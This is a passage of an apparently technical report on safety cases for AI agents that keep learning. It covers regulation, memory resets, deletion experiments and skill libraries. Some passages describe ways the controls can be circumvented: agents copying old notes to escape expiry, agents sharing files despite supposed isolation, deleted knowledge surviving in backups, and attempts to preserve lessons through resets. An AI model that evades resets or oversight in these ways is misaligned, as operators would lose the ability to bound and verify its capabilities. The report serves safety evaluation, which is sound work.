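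*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for systems that keep changing through retraining, new data, new scaffolding or new tools, any of which could invalidate earlier evidence. The developer attaches each claim to a version of the system and links it to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with alert thresholds. The developer also records when each piece of evidence was collected and how it relates to earlier versions. In the worked example, the score on the proxy tasks would be such an indicator, with an alert threshold of 40.

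The template also allows marginal claims, in which the developer argues that a new configuration is about as safe as the previous one. These are convenient because the developer has to examine only what has changed, but they are dangerous for an agent that improves gradually. If each weekly update may add one point to the agent's score, the score can rise from 20 to 50 in thirty weeks while every update passes its comparison. To support an inability claim, the developer therefore has to compare the agent's score with the fixed level $T$, however small the latest update was.

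*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, describes how an operator can check updates before they take effect. The operator turns past failures and incidents into regression tests, which show whether an update has broken something that used to work. The operator first releases the update to a small share of traffic, or runs it alongside the live system without letting it act, and automatically restores the old version if results fall below a set standard. The survey counts changes to prompts, tool descriptions, memory policies and searchable documents as learning, and recommends keeping numbered versions of them.

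Regression tests check whether an update makes a system worse. An inability claim fails when an update makes the agent better at something dangerous, so the operator would also have to test each update on proxy tasks that the agent has always failed, and hold back any update that lets it succeed. Some updates that look like improvements in every ordinary test would then count as failures.

This procedure works well for updates that people release deliberately. But an agent may write dozens of notes in a day, and testing after each one would be far too expensive. An operator could keep new notes in a separate store for a week, test the agent with all of them together and only then let it use them, though the agent would learn more slowly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* acknowledges this drawback in general terms, and suggests strict checks for agents with high-impact tools and looser ones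 for read-only assistants.

Customers may also refuse to show auditors an agent's notes, which can contain trade secrets. A claim about the whole deployment period then depends on the customer's cooperation, for instance through a contract under which the customer runs the proxy tasks itself and reports the scores.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Product regulators have long had to decide when a modified product counts as a new one, and the European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to AI. Providers of high-risk systems, which include systems used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

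The Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The explanatory text on the Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must have assessed the change at that time. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from the Brussels research centre CERRE, concludes that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because anything beyond them could create new risks.

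This has the same structure as a period claim. The provider describes a set of future versions, shows that all of them are acceptable and has to start again if the system leaves the set. CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition avoids some later reassessments, but the provider has to justify more at the start. A developer faces the same choice when deciding how many tasks and what kinds of state its inability claim should cover.

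These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). CERRE gives late 2027 or 2028 as the new dates. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's page still has the older wording, so the details of the exception may have changed.

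The Act's approach fits general-purpose agents poorly. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no first conformity assessment that defines an intended purpose, so there is nothing to compare a later version with. Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends mainly on its purpose. An office assistant whose notes gradually make it good at breaking into servers still has the same purpose, so the rules on substantial modification might never apply to it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to providing a baseline. Developers who sign it report on a model's most serious risks and agree to update the report when they have grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined.

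American rules for medical devices contain an exception similar to the one in the AI Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and their possible effects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. In Europe, medical devices that keep learning fall under both the AI Act and separate device rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes the fit between the two as unclear.

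Approving an AI system's changes in advance can miss their effects on other systems. CERRE illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital, where one AI system estimates how risky surgery would be for a patient, a second uses the estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates become more accurate. The other two now receive scores outside the range for which their providers validated them, and may perform worse although nobody has altered them. The same could happen to agents that read from a shared store. A note that one agent writes within its permitted limits may give another agent, with different tools, an ability that neither developer considered.

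### Whether anyone can cover every reachable state

An obvious objection to requiring a claim that covers the whole deployment period is that nobody can list all the states an agent might reach. A store of a few hundred notes can hold more combinations of text than anyone could test. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that models that modify their own weights give attackers new openings as they are used, and that verification has "no clear stopping point".

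Engineers often make claims about more cases than they could test. A lift maker, for example, tests the lift with more than the permitted weight and posts the limit on a sign, rather than trying every possible group of passengers. This works because weight strains the cable, and a lift that can carry 1,000 kilograms can also carry 600. For an agent, testers would like to find a state so helpful that if the agent fails with it, it will also fail with any other state it could reach.

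They could approximate such a state by having experts write the best notes and scripts they can, short of a complete solution, and giving all of them to the agent. If it still fails every proxy task by a wide margin, it seems unlikely to do better with notes it wrote itself. But the experts may miss a technique that an agent discovers in its eightieth task. A large store can also distract an agent from the one note it needs, so that it fails with more material and succeeds with less. The test therefore gives strong evidence about the states the agent could reach, but doesn't prove that it would fail in every one.

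Developers can also gather evidence from existing stores. If a developer picks 300 of its 10,000 deployed agents at random and none passes the proxy tasks, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its agents would pass. Nearly a hundred agents could still pass, so random samples are best at detecting growth that affects many customers. To find rare cases, the developer would do better to examine the agents with the longest histories, the most unusual data or the largest recent gains on ordinary work.

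Malicious users are harder to account for because they can write almost anything into an agent's notes. If the permitted state includes every possible text, it includes complete instructions for an attack, and almost any agent that can follow instructions would count as dangerous. But the person who wrote those instructions could already carry out the attack, and the agent may have added little except speed. A sensible claim would cover states that a user could produce without already being able to cause the harm. It would also have to cover memory stores that one person fills and another copies, since the second person gains an ability they lacked.

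The complaint about the stopping point has a more direct answer, which is that a period claim stops at the end of the period. The developer only has to verify what the agent might become in the next 150 tasks, and can then start again from whatever the store contains. A shorter period means fewer states to check and less possible change, but the developer has to run more tests. This seems workable for agents that store a limited amount of readable text. If an agent's weights change without limit, the longest period a developer could defend may be too short to be useful, and the developer would then have to rely on safeguards instead of arguing that the agent lacks the capability.

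## The view that stored state should be limited

On the limited-state view, an agent should regularly return to the state its developer tested, so that the original test results apply to it again.

If an agent's stored state is completely reset every 150 tasks, a safety claim that holds for 150 tasks also holds for a year of use, unless the level of capability that is dangerous falls during that year. Without resets, the claim has to cover every way the agent might change over the year.

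Resets also help against misuse spread over many sessions, because an agent that forgets each conversation can't combine material from different sessions. A malicious user would have to supply all the material at once, which a filter is more likely to detect.

But even with resets, it isn't enough to test the agent from a cold start, with empty persistent state. The result is exact only right after a reset. By its 150th task the agent has learned something, so the developer still has to test an agent with that much experience or leave a margin for what it has learned.

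### Proposals for bounded and readable memory

DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that agents will become less predictable if they keep records of events they took part in. Nobody can know before release which events an agent will record, because people and other agents influence those events. It is also hard to foresee how the agent will use a memory later. In his example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. The robot later enters the neighbour's flat to get sugar for baking, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission.

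DeChant proposes four principles. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories, users should be able to add and delete them, and their format should let users detach them from the rest of the system. The agent should not be able to edit them. Of the four, detachability matters most for an inability claim, because an operator who can remove every memory can return the agent to the state in which it was tested. DeChant accepts that detachable memory may make agents less capable, because human memories are spread across many parts of the brain and some of their uses may depend on that. He also sees a tension between letting users edit memories and preventing agents from doing so.

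Public information is hard to keep from an agent with internet access, even if the developer removed it from the training data. DeChant points out that an agent's own history is easier to withhold because it isn't publicly available. Limits on memory should therefore be better at withholding local knowledge, such as the layout of a company's network, than at withholding a general technique that the agent can look up again.

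Some safety researchers who write about continual learning want a limit on how far updates can take an agent from the tested version, and want people to be able to see what has changed. They would like agents to store most lessons as plain text, to save them through explicit tool calls and to let people edit or undo every entry. They expect agents to store some lessons more efficiently in weights, but hope to keep that share small.

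One of their ideas for agents whose weights do change is to add up how far the updated model's choice of words diverges from the released model's, and to switch to the released model once the total passes a limit. This would bound behaviour better than capability, because a password the model has learned is only a few words long, so the model could output it before reaching the limit. Plain text also has a drawback, because it is much easier to copy than weights, so an agent's lessons can spread to places that a reset doesn't reach.

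### What each limit bounds

For a full reset, the operator saves an image of the tested agent, including its weights, scaffold and starting files. After a fixed number of tasks, the operator stops the agent, discards everything it has written, restores the image and checks that the files match. This limits how much experience the agent can accumulate in any form.

Under expiry by age, the software dates each entry and deletes it individually at a set age. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory* page, the coding assistant Copilot stores facts about the software projects it works on and deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. The timer may restart when Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry. At five tasks a day, a strict 28-day limit would leave an agent with notes from at most 140 tasks. If use restarts the timer, the most helpful notes may never expire. An agent can also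 get around a strict limit by copying an old note into a new one.

A cap on size forces the agent to delete or compress something once its store is full. A small store is easier for people to read, but a cap is a poor way to limit capability. The web-hosting agent's sequence of recovery commands takes up only a few lines, and an agent that has to choose what to keep will probably keep notes like that and drop the useless ones.

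With read-only memory, a person reviews the store, and the agent can consult it but not change it. The developer can test the agent with the exact text it will use, and retest it when somebody updates that text. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store shared across an organisation, alongside individual users' stores that agents can also write to. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a similar option for single conversations, in which the chat can use existing memories if the user chooses personalisation but doesn't create or update any.

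Deletion by source removes what an agent learned from a particular person, file or session. The software has to record which sources each memory came from. When an operator rejects a source, the software deletes it and everything derived from it, then rebuilds any summary that also drew on other sources. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) proposes a system that does this with a graph of the dependencies between messages. The method limits the influence of sources that somebody has identified as harmful, but it doesn't limit what the agent learns from the rest.

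Rollback restores an earlier saved version of the agent's state instead of an empty one. For text, the operator needs a version history. Anthropic's service keeps one and logs which agent and session each memory came from. For skills, the operator also has to restore compatible versions of the tools that the skills' code calls. For a weight adapter, the operator unloads the current one and loads an earlier one or none. Unloading the adapter recovers the release weights exactly if nobody has merged it into them. Rollback limits the agent's state only if the developer tested the restored version.

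*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing rollback as a recovery procedure before anyone needs it. It also warns that some of an agent's actions have irreversible effects outside it, so operators should identify those actions in advance and control them more strictly. If the web-hosting agent has created a login for itself on a server, restoring its old notes doesn't remove the login.

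### What agents can do after a deletion

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) measured an agent's capabilities before and after deleting specific knowledge. They placed 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours, with files for memory but no assigned task. Nearly all discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra building blocks. The researchers then erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and asked it to build as many five-block towers as it could in an hour. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers. The agent built an average of six towers with its files intact and two with the edited files. Its scores on three other tasks did not change.

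Another agent had learned to throw blocks while jumping. With its files intact, it landed a block on the island's highest point in 60 seconds. After the researchers erased the technique, the agent still did it, but took 19 minutes. In a test with a ten-minute limit, it would have appeared to have lost the ability.

Deletion can also make an agent more capable. A third agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers erased the note. Rolling back changes to an agent's skills can have the same effect. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), agents rewrote their own skills for 30 rounds without feedback, and their success rates fell by about 13 percentage points. Restoring some of the lost material raised the rates by 10.4 points for one model and 7.9 for the other. A full reset avoids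 such surprises because it restores a state the developer has tested, while a partial deletion produces an untested one.

The island experiment shows that precise deletion can work, though under favourable conditions. Cloos and colleagues edited three selected agents, and they knew which technique to look for. An agent could also relearn a deleted technique, since nearly all the agents had found the rock trick within 30 hours of starting with empty files.

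Privacy researchers have tested how much information survives a less thorough deletion. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) stored an invented secret code in a small language model's memory, had software copy the records into a summary, and then deleted the original record. A single question recovered the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of content. Matched systems that had never received the code did not produce it in any case. The recovery is unsurprising because the summary repeated the records word for word.

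A second experiment by Saleh and colleagues is more relevant to dangerous procedures, which may survive as harmless-looking pieces. Memory no longer contained the whole code, only its parts in separate records and a public rule for combining them. Across three models, a single question recovered the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the software deleted everything it had recorded as derived from the original. But the researchers had built the system to record every derived item, which a working product can't guarantee.

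They also found that a scoring error can make a failed deletion look successful. Two models scored zero under one answer format, although about three quarters of their replies contained the code, because the scoring program looked for the answer in the wrong field. A developer checking whether a reset worked could make the same mistake and conclude that information had been deleted when the agent could still reproduce it.

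Even after a message and everything derived from it are deleted, an agent can still infer the deleted fact if other messages support it. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 facts in three memory systems. After the experimenters deleted the message that disclosed a fact, along with everything derived from it, the agent could still recover the fact in 85–99% of cases. When a language model then chose more memories to delete from twenty candidates, the agent could still recover the fact in 39–76% of cases.

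In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rolled back only one part of an agent's state. He rewrote the agent's description of itself to make the agent more decisive, let it collect memories under that description and then restored the original text. On a seven-point scale of decisiveness, the agent scored 2.0 at first, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the rollback, so $(5.4-2.0)/(7.0-2.0) = 0.68$ of the shift remained. The test used five tasks and one model family, and it measured style rather than capability, but it shows that an operator can restore the most visible file without restoring the agent's behaviour. None of these experiments rolled back a weight adapter.

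### Where copies survive a reset

An agent's memory usually contains a lot of text the agent wrote itself. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test where a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. The system retrieves old memories when it writes new ones, so a detail can pass through several generations of memories. The paper also reports that mem0, a widely known memory framework, copies the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Databases and backups can keep further copies. An agent that can't read these copies gains nothing from them, but an operator who restores a backup may bring the deleted memory back.

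Consumer products also store information in several places. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something to remove it from the memory summary, saved memories, chats, library files and connected apps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking an agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud lowers the memory's rating but doesn't permanently delete it. Ohrimenko found that language models can sometimes still use information after responding that they have forgotten it.

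GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) explains that administrators can switch off memory for a project, which stops Copilot from reading or storing facts about it but doesn't delete existing facts. If another administrator later switches memory back on, any facts that haven't expired may be available again.

In a company, the most useful copies of what an agent has learned will often be outside its memory. Suppose the web-hosting agent saves its misconfiguration script in the company's code repository, an engineer copies it to a shared folder, and a second agent describes it in its own notes. If the company then empties the first agent's store, that agent can still find the script in the repository and run it on its next task. Everyone has followed ordinary working practice, and the script is useful enough that nobody would want to delete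 it. Agents may also pass information to one another directly. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had shared messages and files.

A model can also reproduce deleted content from its weights and write it back to memory, a loop that *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls backflow. If a developer has trained an adapter on an agent's sessions, the agent could recreate its deleted notes this way. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) adds tools as another source, since an agent may still find a fact by searching the web after losing it from both its weights and its memory.

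### How incomplete resets affect the growth curve

In the invented example from the previous section, an agent's score on its proxy tasks after $n$ tasks is $20 + 5\log_2(1 + n/10)$. A score of 50 is dangerous, and the developer wants to keep the score at or below 40, which allows 150 tasks. Suppose the developer resets the agent every 150 tasks, but a fraction $f$ of its experience survives each reset.

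Just before the first reset the agent has 150 tasks of experience, and just before the second it has $150 + 150f$. The peak keeps rising towards

$$150(1 + f + f^2 + \dots) = \frac{150}{1-f}.$$

The last column shows how often the developer would have to reset the agent to keep its long-run peak at 40.

| Fraction surviving, $f$ | Peak experience, in tasks | Peak score | Tasks between resets to stay at 40 |
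|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 40 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 167 | 41 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 45 | 75 |
| 0.76 | 625 | 50 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1,500 | 56 | 15 |

A small leak does little harm, because the curve flattens and the extra point fits within the margin. With $f$ at 0.9, the agent passes the dangerous level after about 830 tasks, compared with 630 without resets. At five tasks a day, the resets delay that by about forty days.

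Estimating $f$ is difficult. The recovery rates from the privacy experiments can't be used as estimates because they measure recovery of single facts after a targeted deletion, not capability after a full reset. The fraction of text that survives could also mislead. People copy a script to a shared folder because it works, so 5% of an agent's files might contain most of what made it more capable. A developer could estimate $f$ more directly by running the proxy tasks just before and just after a reset, with the agent's usual access to repositories and shared folders, and comparing both scores with the score from a cold start.

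### What limits cost

The main drawback of limiting stored state is that it makes agents less useful. On the simulated island, agents with 30 hours of notes placed an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents with empty files. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) compares full resets with a method that traces the effects of a faulty memory and repairs only those. On a controlled benchmark, the selective method corrected the outcome in 85.3% of cases and kept all the harmless memories, while full resets corrected at most 41% and kept none. An operator would therefore usually prefer selective repair for ordinary maintenance. But an operator making an inability claim has a reason to choose a full reset, because a memory that is harmless in itself can still help with a dangerous task.

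Resets can also destroy evidence. DeChant argues that memories help people monitor agents and explain the agents' actions. If an agent breaks into a server and then loses its notes, investigators may be unable to tell whether it worked out the attack itself or got the method from a user. An operator could archive each store before the reset in a place that no agent can read, but this conflicts with a user's request for permanent deletion. OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, so an investigation that begins after that would be too late to use them.

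Both developers and customers have reasons to loosen the limits. In January 2026, GitHub introduced Copilot's memory as a preview that users had to switch on, and said memories would expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026). Two months later, it turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). GitHub said the change would let users spend less time explaining context again. If agents with unlimited memory do noticeably better work, developers who impose limits may lose customers to those who don't, including developers of open-weight models. Users can also get around a reset by saving the agent's notes themselves and loading them into the next session.

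### When the claim depends on resets

An enforced reset is a safeguard, like monitoring that blocks dangerous requests, so an inability claim can't rely on it. Someone who steals the weights has no reason to reset the agent every 150 tasks.

A developer that relies on resets therefore needs to argue both that an agent with at most 150 tasks of experience lacks the dangerous capability and that the agent never gets more experience than that. The second is a control argument and needs its own evidence, such as a record of every reset and the results of a red team's attempts to preserve a lesson through a reset.

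In the worked example, skipping one reset would let the score rise to about 45, and the agent would reach 50 only after four skipped resets in a row. Four failures in a row would be extremely unlikely if each reset failed independently 1% of the time, but an administrator who turns resets off because a customer complained cancels all of them at once.

The inability argument can be sufficient on its own if the agent would stay below the dangerous level of capability without resets. The developer may still want resets because they reduce the number of states it has to test. If the agent would become dangerous without resets, it lacks the capability only as long as somebody keeps resetting it.

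## How much agents gain from code they write and reuse

An agent with fixed weights can save a program that worked and run it again months later. Researchers disagree about whether a growing library of such programs gives the agent new abilities or only lets it do familiar things faster. If the library only saves effort, testers can account for it by giving the agent more time and more attempts in pre-release tests. But if it adds abilities, an agent with an empty library may fail its proxy tasks no matter how long it tries, then pass them a few months later once the library has grown.

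Because every test allows a limited number of attempts, it can be hard to tell whether a library lets an agent do new tasks or just do the same tasks in fewer attempts. If a task takes 500 attempts without a library and five with one, testers who stop after 50 will probably see only failures without the library.

### How Voyager builds its library

Much of the later work on self-written skills starts from Voyager. In Minecraft, the game it plays, players gather materials and craft them into better and better tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and never changed its weights. The agent stored what it learned as JavaScript functions, in a cycle of six steps:

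1. GPT-4 proposes a task. It receives the agent's inventory and surroundings and a list of past successes and failures, with instructions to discover as many different things as possible but to avoid tasks that are still too hard. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
2. The software looks for relevant skills. GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for the task, and the software uses it, together with feedback from the game, to pick five skills from the library.
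3. GPT-4 writes a function for the task. The function can call basic commands that the researchers supplied, such as mining a block, as well as the skills from the library.
4. The game runs the function. GPT-4 receives any error messages and progress reports, for example that the agent needs seven more iron ingots, and revises the code.
5. Another instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic. It checks the agent's inventory and surroundings, decides whether the agent has completed the task, and suggests a correction if not. After four failed rounds the agent moves on to something else.
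6. If the critic is satisfied, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the function. The software converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and files the function under it.

One stored skill, smeltFiveRawIron, shows how the agent builds on earlier work. If the agent has no furnace, the function calls another skill, craftFurnace, so GPT-4 didn't have to work out again how to make one when it wrote smeltFiveRawIron. The function then finds an empty space next to the agent, puts the furnace there and smelts the iron with coal. The agent needs the ingots to make an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine diamonds.

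The critic checks the result of a single run, so a flawed function can get into the library. One skill that Wang and colleagues print, craftWoodenPlanks, seems to have such a flaw. It searches the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none, but then chooses the type of plank based on the original search, which found nothing. As printed, it works only if the agent already has a log.

### What the library added in Minecraft

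Wang and colleagues gave each agent three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting. AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into smaller ones, needed 135 rounds on average to make an iron tool, and Voyager needed 21. Two other methods, ReAct and Reflexion, didn't produce a wooden tool. But Voyager without its library needed only 29 rounds, so most of its lead over AutoGPT didn't come from the library. Choosing tasks at random instead of using the curriculum cut the number of different items the agent found by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%.

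The best evidence for a new ability is that Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, after 102 rounds, and never made one without its library. However, an agent that succeeds a third of the time will fail three times in a row in about 30% of cases, so the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also found that the agent without a library tended to stop discovering new items late in a run, which fits with harder items depending on stored skills.

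They then moved the agents to a new world with an empty inventory and gave them four unfamiliar tasks, with a limit of 50 rounds. The table gives the average number of rounds in successful runs and how many of three runs succeeded.

| Task | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without its library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | none | 39 (1 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 19 (3 of 3) |
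| Golden sword | none | 30 (1 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | none | none | 27 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | none | 30 (2 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs with its library and in 11 without it. Here the library mainly saved effort, cutting the number of rounds by 22% to 47%.

AutoGPT had no successes without Voyager's library and four with it. The same model, GPT-4, completed nearly all of the tasks in Voyager's scaffold without the library, so AutoGPT's earlier failures reflected poor elicitation. Someone who had tested only AutoGPT might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 couldn't do these tasks and that the library gave it a new ability.

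### Skills that an agent tests before reuse

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent agent that checks each skill before adding it to its library. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, first solves a task without skills. It then turns the record of a successful run into a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and tests. If there are tests, the software runs them in an isolated environment and registers the skill only once they pass. After a failure, the agent patches the package and tries again.

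Most skills were checked less rigorously than this. The agent wrote 50 packages for SkillsBench, a set of practical tasks in areas such as data analysis and engineering. Only four included tests, and 45 contained only instructions. When a package has no tests, the agent relies on trial runs and on evidence from the run that produced the skill.

Across 75 tasks with five runs each, the agent averaged 46.95% without skills and 53.42% with skills it had written. It needed a successful run to learn from, so it wrote usable skills for only 47 tasks. Lin and colleagues counted the other 28 as zero in both averages. On the 47 tasks, the agent's score rose from 74.92% to 85.24%.

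Before it had any skills, the agent scored essentially nothing on the 28 tasks for which it later wrote none. Its scores of 74.92% on the other 47 tasks and 46.95% on all 75 both equal about 35.2 full successes. Its own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already do at least sometimes, but the experiment didn't test whether they could help with tasks it always failed. Skills can help with such tasks, since by the same calculation the agent scored about 24% on those 28 when people supplied the skills.

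The gains were sometimes large on tasks the agent could do. One task was to write a program that groups events in compressed log files into sessions. The agent succeeded in one run out of five without a skill and in all five with a skill. But testers who gave an agent with a 20% success rate five attempts would have had a 67% chance of seeing at least one success, so they would probably have noticed the ability before release. Skills also cut the median time per task on the 47 tasks from 729 to 435 seconds.

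Lin and colleagues warn that they may have overstated the gains, since they retested each skill on the task that produced it. They suggest that future agents could also extract partial skills from failed runs. That would matter more for claims that an agent cannot do a task, because the agent could then accumulate useful code for a task it has never completed.

### A skill library for desktop software

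*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, September 2026) reports a longer comparison. Its agent operates ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The agent repeated the same tasks for 20 to 40 rounds, depending on the program. Its skill library stayed empty for the first five rounds, after which another model could add, edit or delete skills between rounds. A control agent did the same tasks with a library that stayed empty throughout.

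The agent with skills scored higher in all four programs once its library was available. But the two agents had already scored differently during the warm-up, when both libraries were empty. The last column subtracts that initial gap.

| Program | Score with skills | Score of control | Gap during warm-up | Gap after warm-up | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editing) | 80.2% | 74.4% | −4.0 | +5.7 | +9.7 |
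| VLC (media player) | 64.0% | 45.4% | +4.7 | +18.6 | +13.9 |
| Writer (word processing) | 63.9% | 52.0% | +9.1 | +11.8 | +2.7 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 74.7% | 62.3% | −6.7 | +12.4 | +19.1 |

In Writer, most of the apparent gain was present before the agent had any skills. The correction makes the gain in Thunderbird look larger, but the warm-up gap between the agents there is based on only 75 attempts each, so it may be largely due to chance. Hu and colleagues ran each condition once per program and don't claim to have isolated the effect of the skills.

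Two features of the experiment make it harder to tell what the agent learned for itself. Kimi K2.5, a general model, wrote the skills, while a smaller model trained for computer use carried out the tasks, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed from Kimi K2.5 to the smaller model. The skill-writing process also received the official score after every attempt. A deployed agent often has no such score, and in an experiment described earlier, agents that rewrote their skills without feedback got worse.

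Hu and colleagues didn't test the library on new tasks. Their closest evidence is from GIMP, where 43.3% of the skills the agent looked up came from a different task, but they can't tell whether the agent followed those skills or benefited from them.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Some agents also edit the program that runs them. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one. It picks an agent, preferring those that score well and have produced few successors. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive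 if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a subset of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. This run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout and took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate of an agent running on o3-mini rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winner scored higher, at 38%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to choose among agents, which shows how selection can inflate a result.

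The gain depends heavily on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a very simple agent that could run commands but could only view or replace entire files. Later versions could edit individual lines, make several attempts and choose the best. The final agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Testers who started with the open-source agent would have brought out about as much of the model's ability. On Polyglot, though, the evolved agent far outperformed Aider, an established coding agent built by people, so testers can't count on existing scaffolds to match what an agent might write for itself.

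In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the agent learn from comparisons as well as from single failures. The agent can compare two of its own attempts, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the success rate on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2% after 24 rewrites. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, a difference of only six tasks.

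Liu and colleagues then tried the Polyglot scaffold on harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which the agent hadn't seen while it evolved. The success rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. A scaffold from an earlier method had also raised the Polyglot score markedly, but it lowered the SWE-bench Pro score to 13.3%. An agent's rewrites can therefore help in general or only on the tasks it evolved on, and the score on those original tasks doesn't show which.

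A scaffold evolved with one model can also help another. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its success rate rose from 19% to 59.5%. If a developer tests a new model with a simple scaffold, a customer who connects the model to an old evolved scaffold could therefore get a much more capable agent than the one the developer tested.

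These systems evolve in a separate search that scores each version on a benchmark. An agent in ordinary use is closer to Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a software problem, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### When combining skills extends an agent's reach

A library helps most with long tasks that an agent can divide into steps and check one at a time. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time. The chance that it completes all of them in one go is

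$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008,$$

or about one in 1,250. Testers who allowed 100 complete attempts would see no success 92% of the time. But if the agent can tell when a step has worked and save the code, it needs an average of only $20/0.7 \approx 29$ tries to collect all 20 steps. It has become no better at solving any single step for the first time, yet it can now do a task that was practically out of reach.

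When an agent runs many saved steps in sequence, each step has to be very reliable. If each of 20 steps works 99% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 82% of the time. At 95%, it succeeds only 36% of the time. An agent can do better than this if it notices failed steps and repeats them.

Mistakes by the critic limit this process. Wang and colleagues mention a critic that failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider, so the agent would discard a working skill. If the critic instead accepts a faulty skill, that skill enters the library, where other functions may come to depend on it. For example, smeltFiveRawIron relies on craftFurnace when the agent has no furnace, so it would fail if craftFurnace stopped working.

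A skill can also pass every check and then fail under slightly different conditions. In one of Lin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to control a simulated heating system. It succeeded in 80% of runs by trial and error without a skill, and in 20% with one. The skill recorded a calibration procedure that had worked once, but random variation in the measurements sometimes made it produce unstable settings.

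In 309 tests, the five skills Voyager retrieved included the right one 96.5% of the time, so retrieval was not a serious problem. When the search misses, the agent may still be able to write the code again, so it loses time rather than the ability. Larger libraries with many similar entries would be harder to search.

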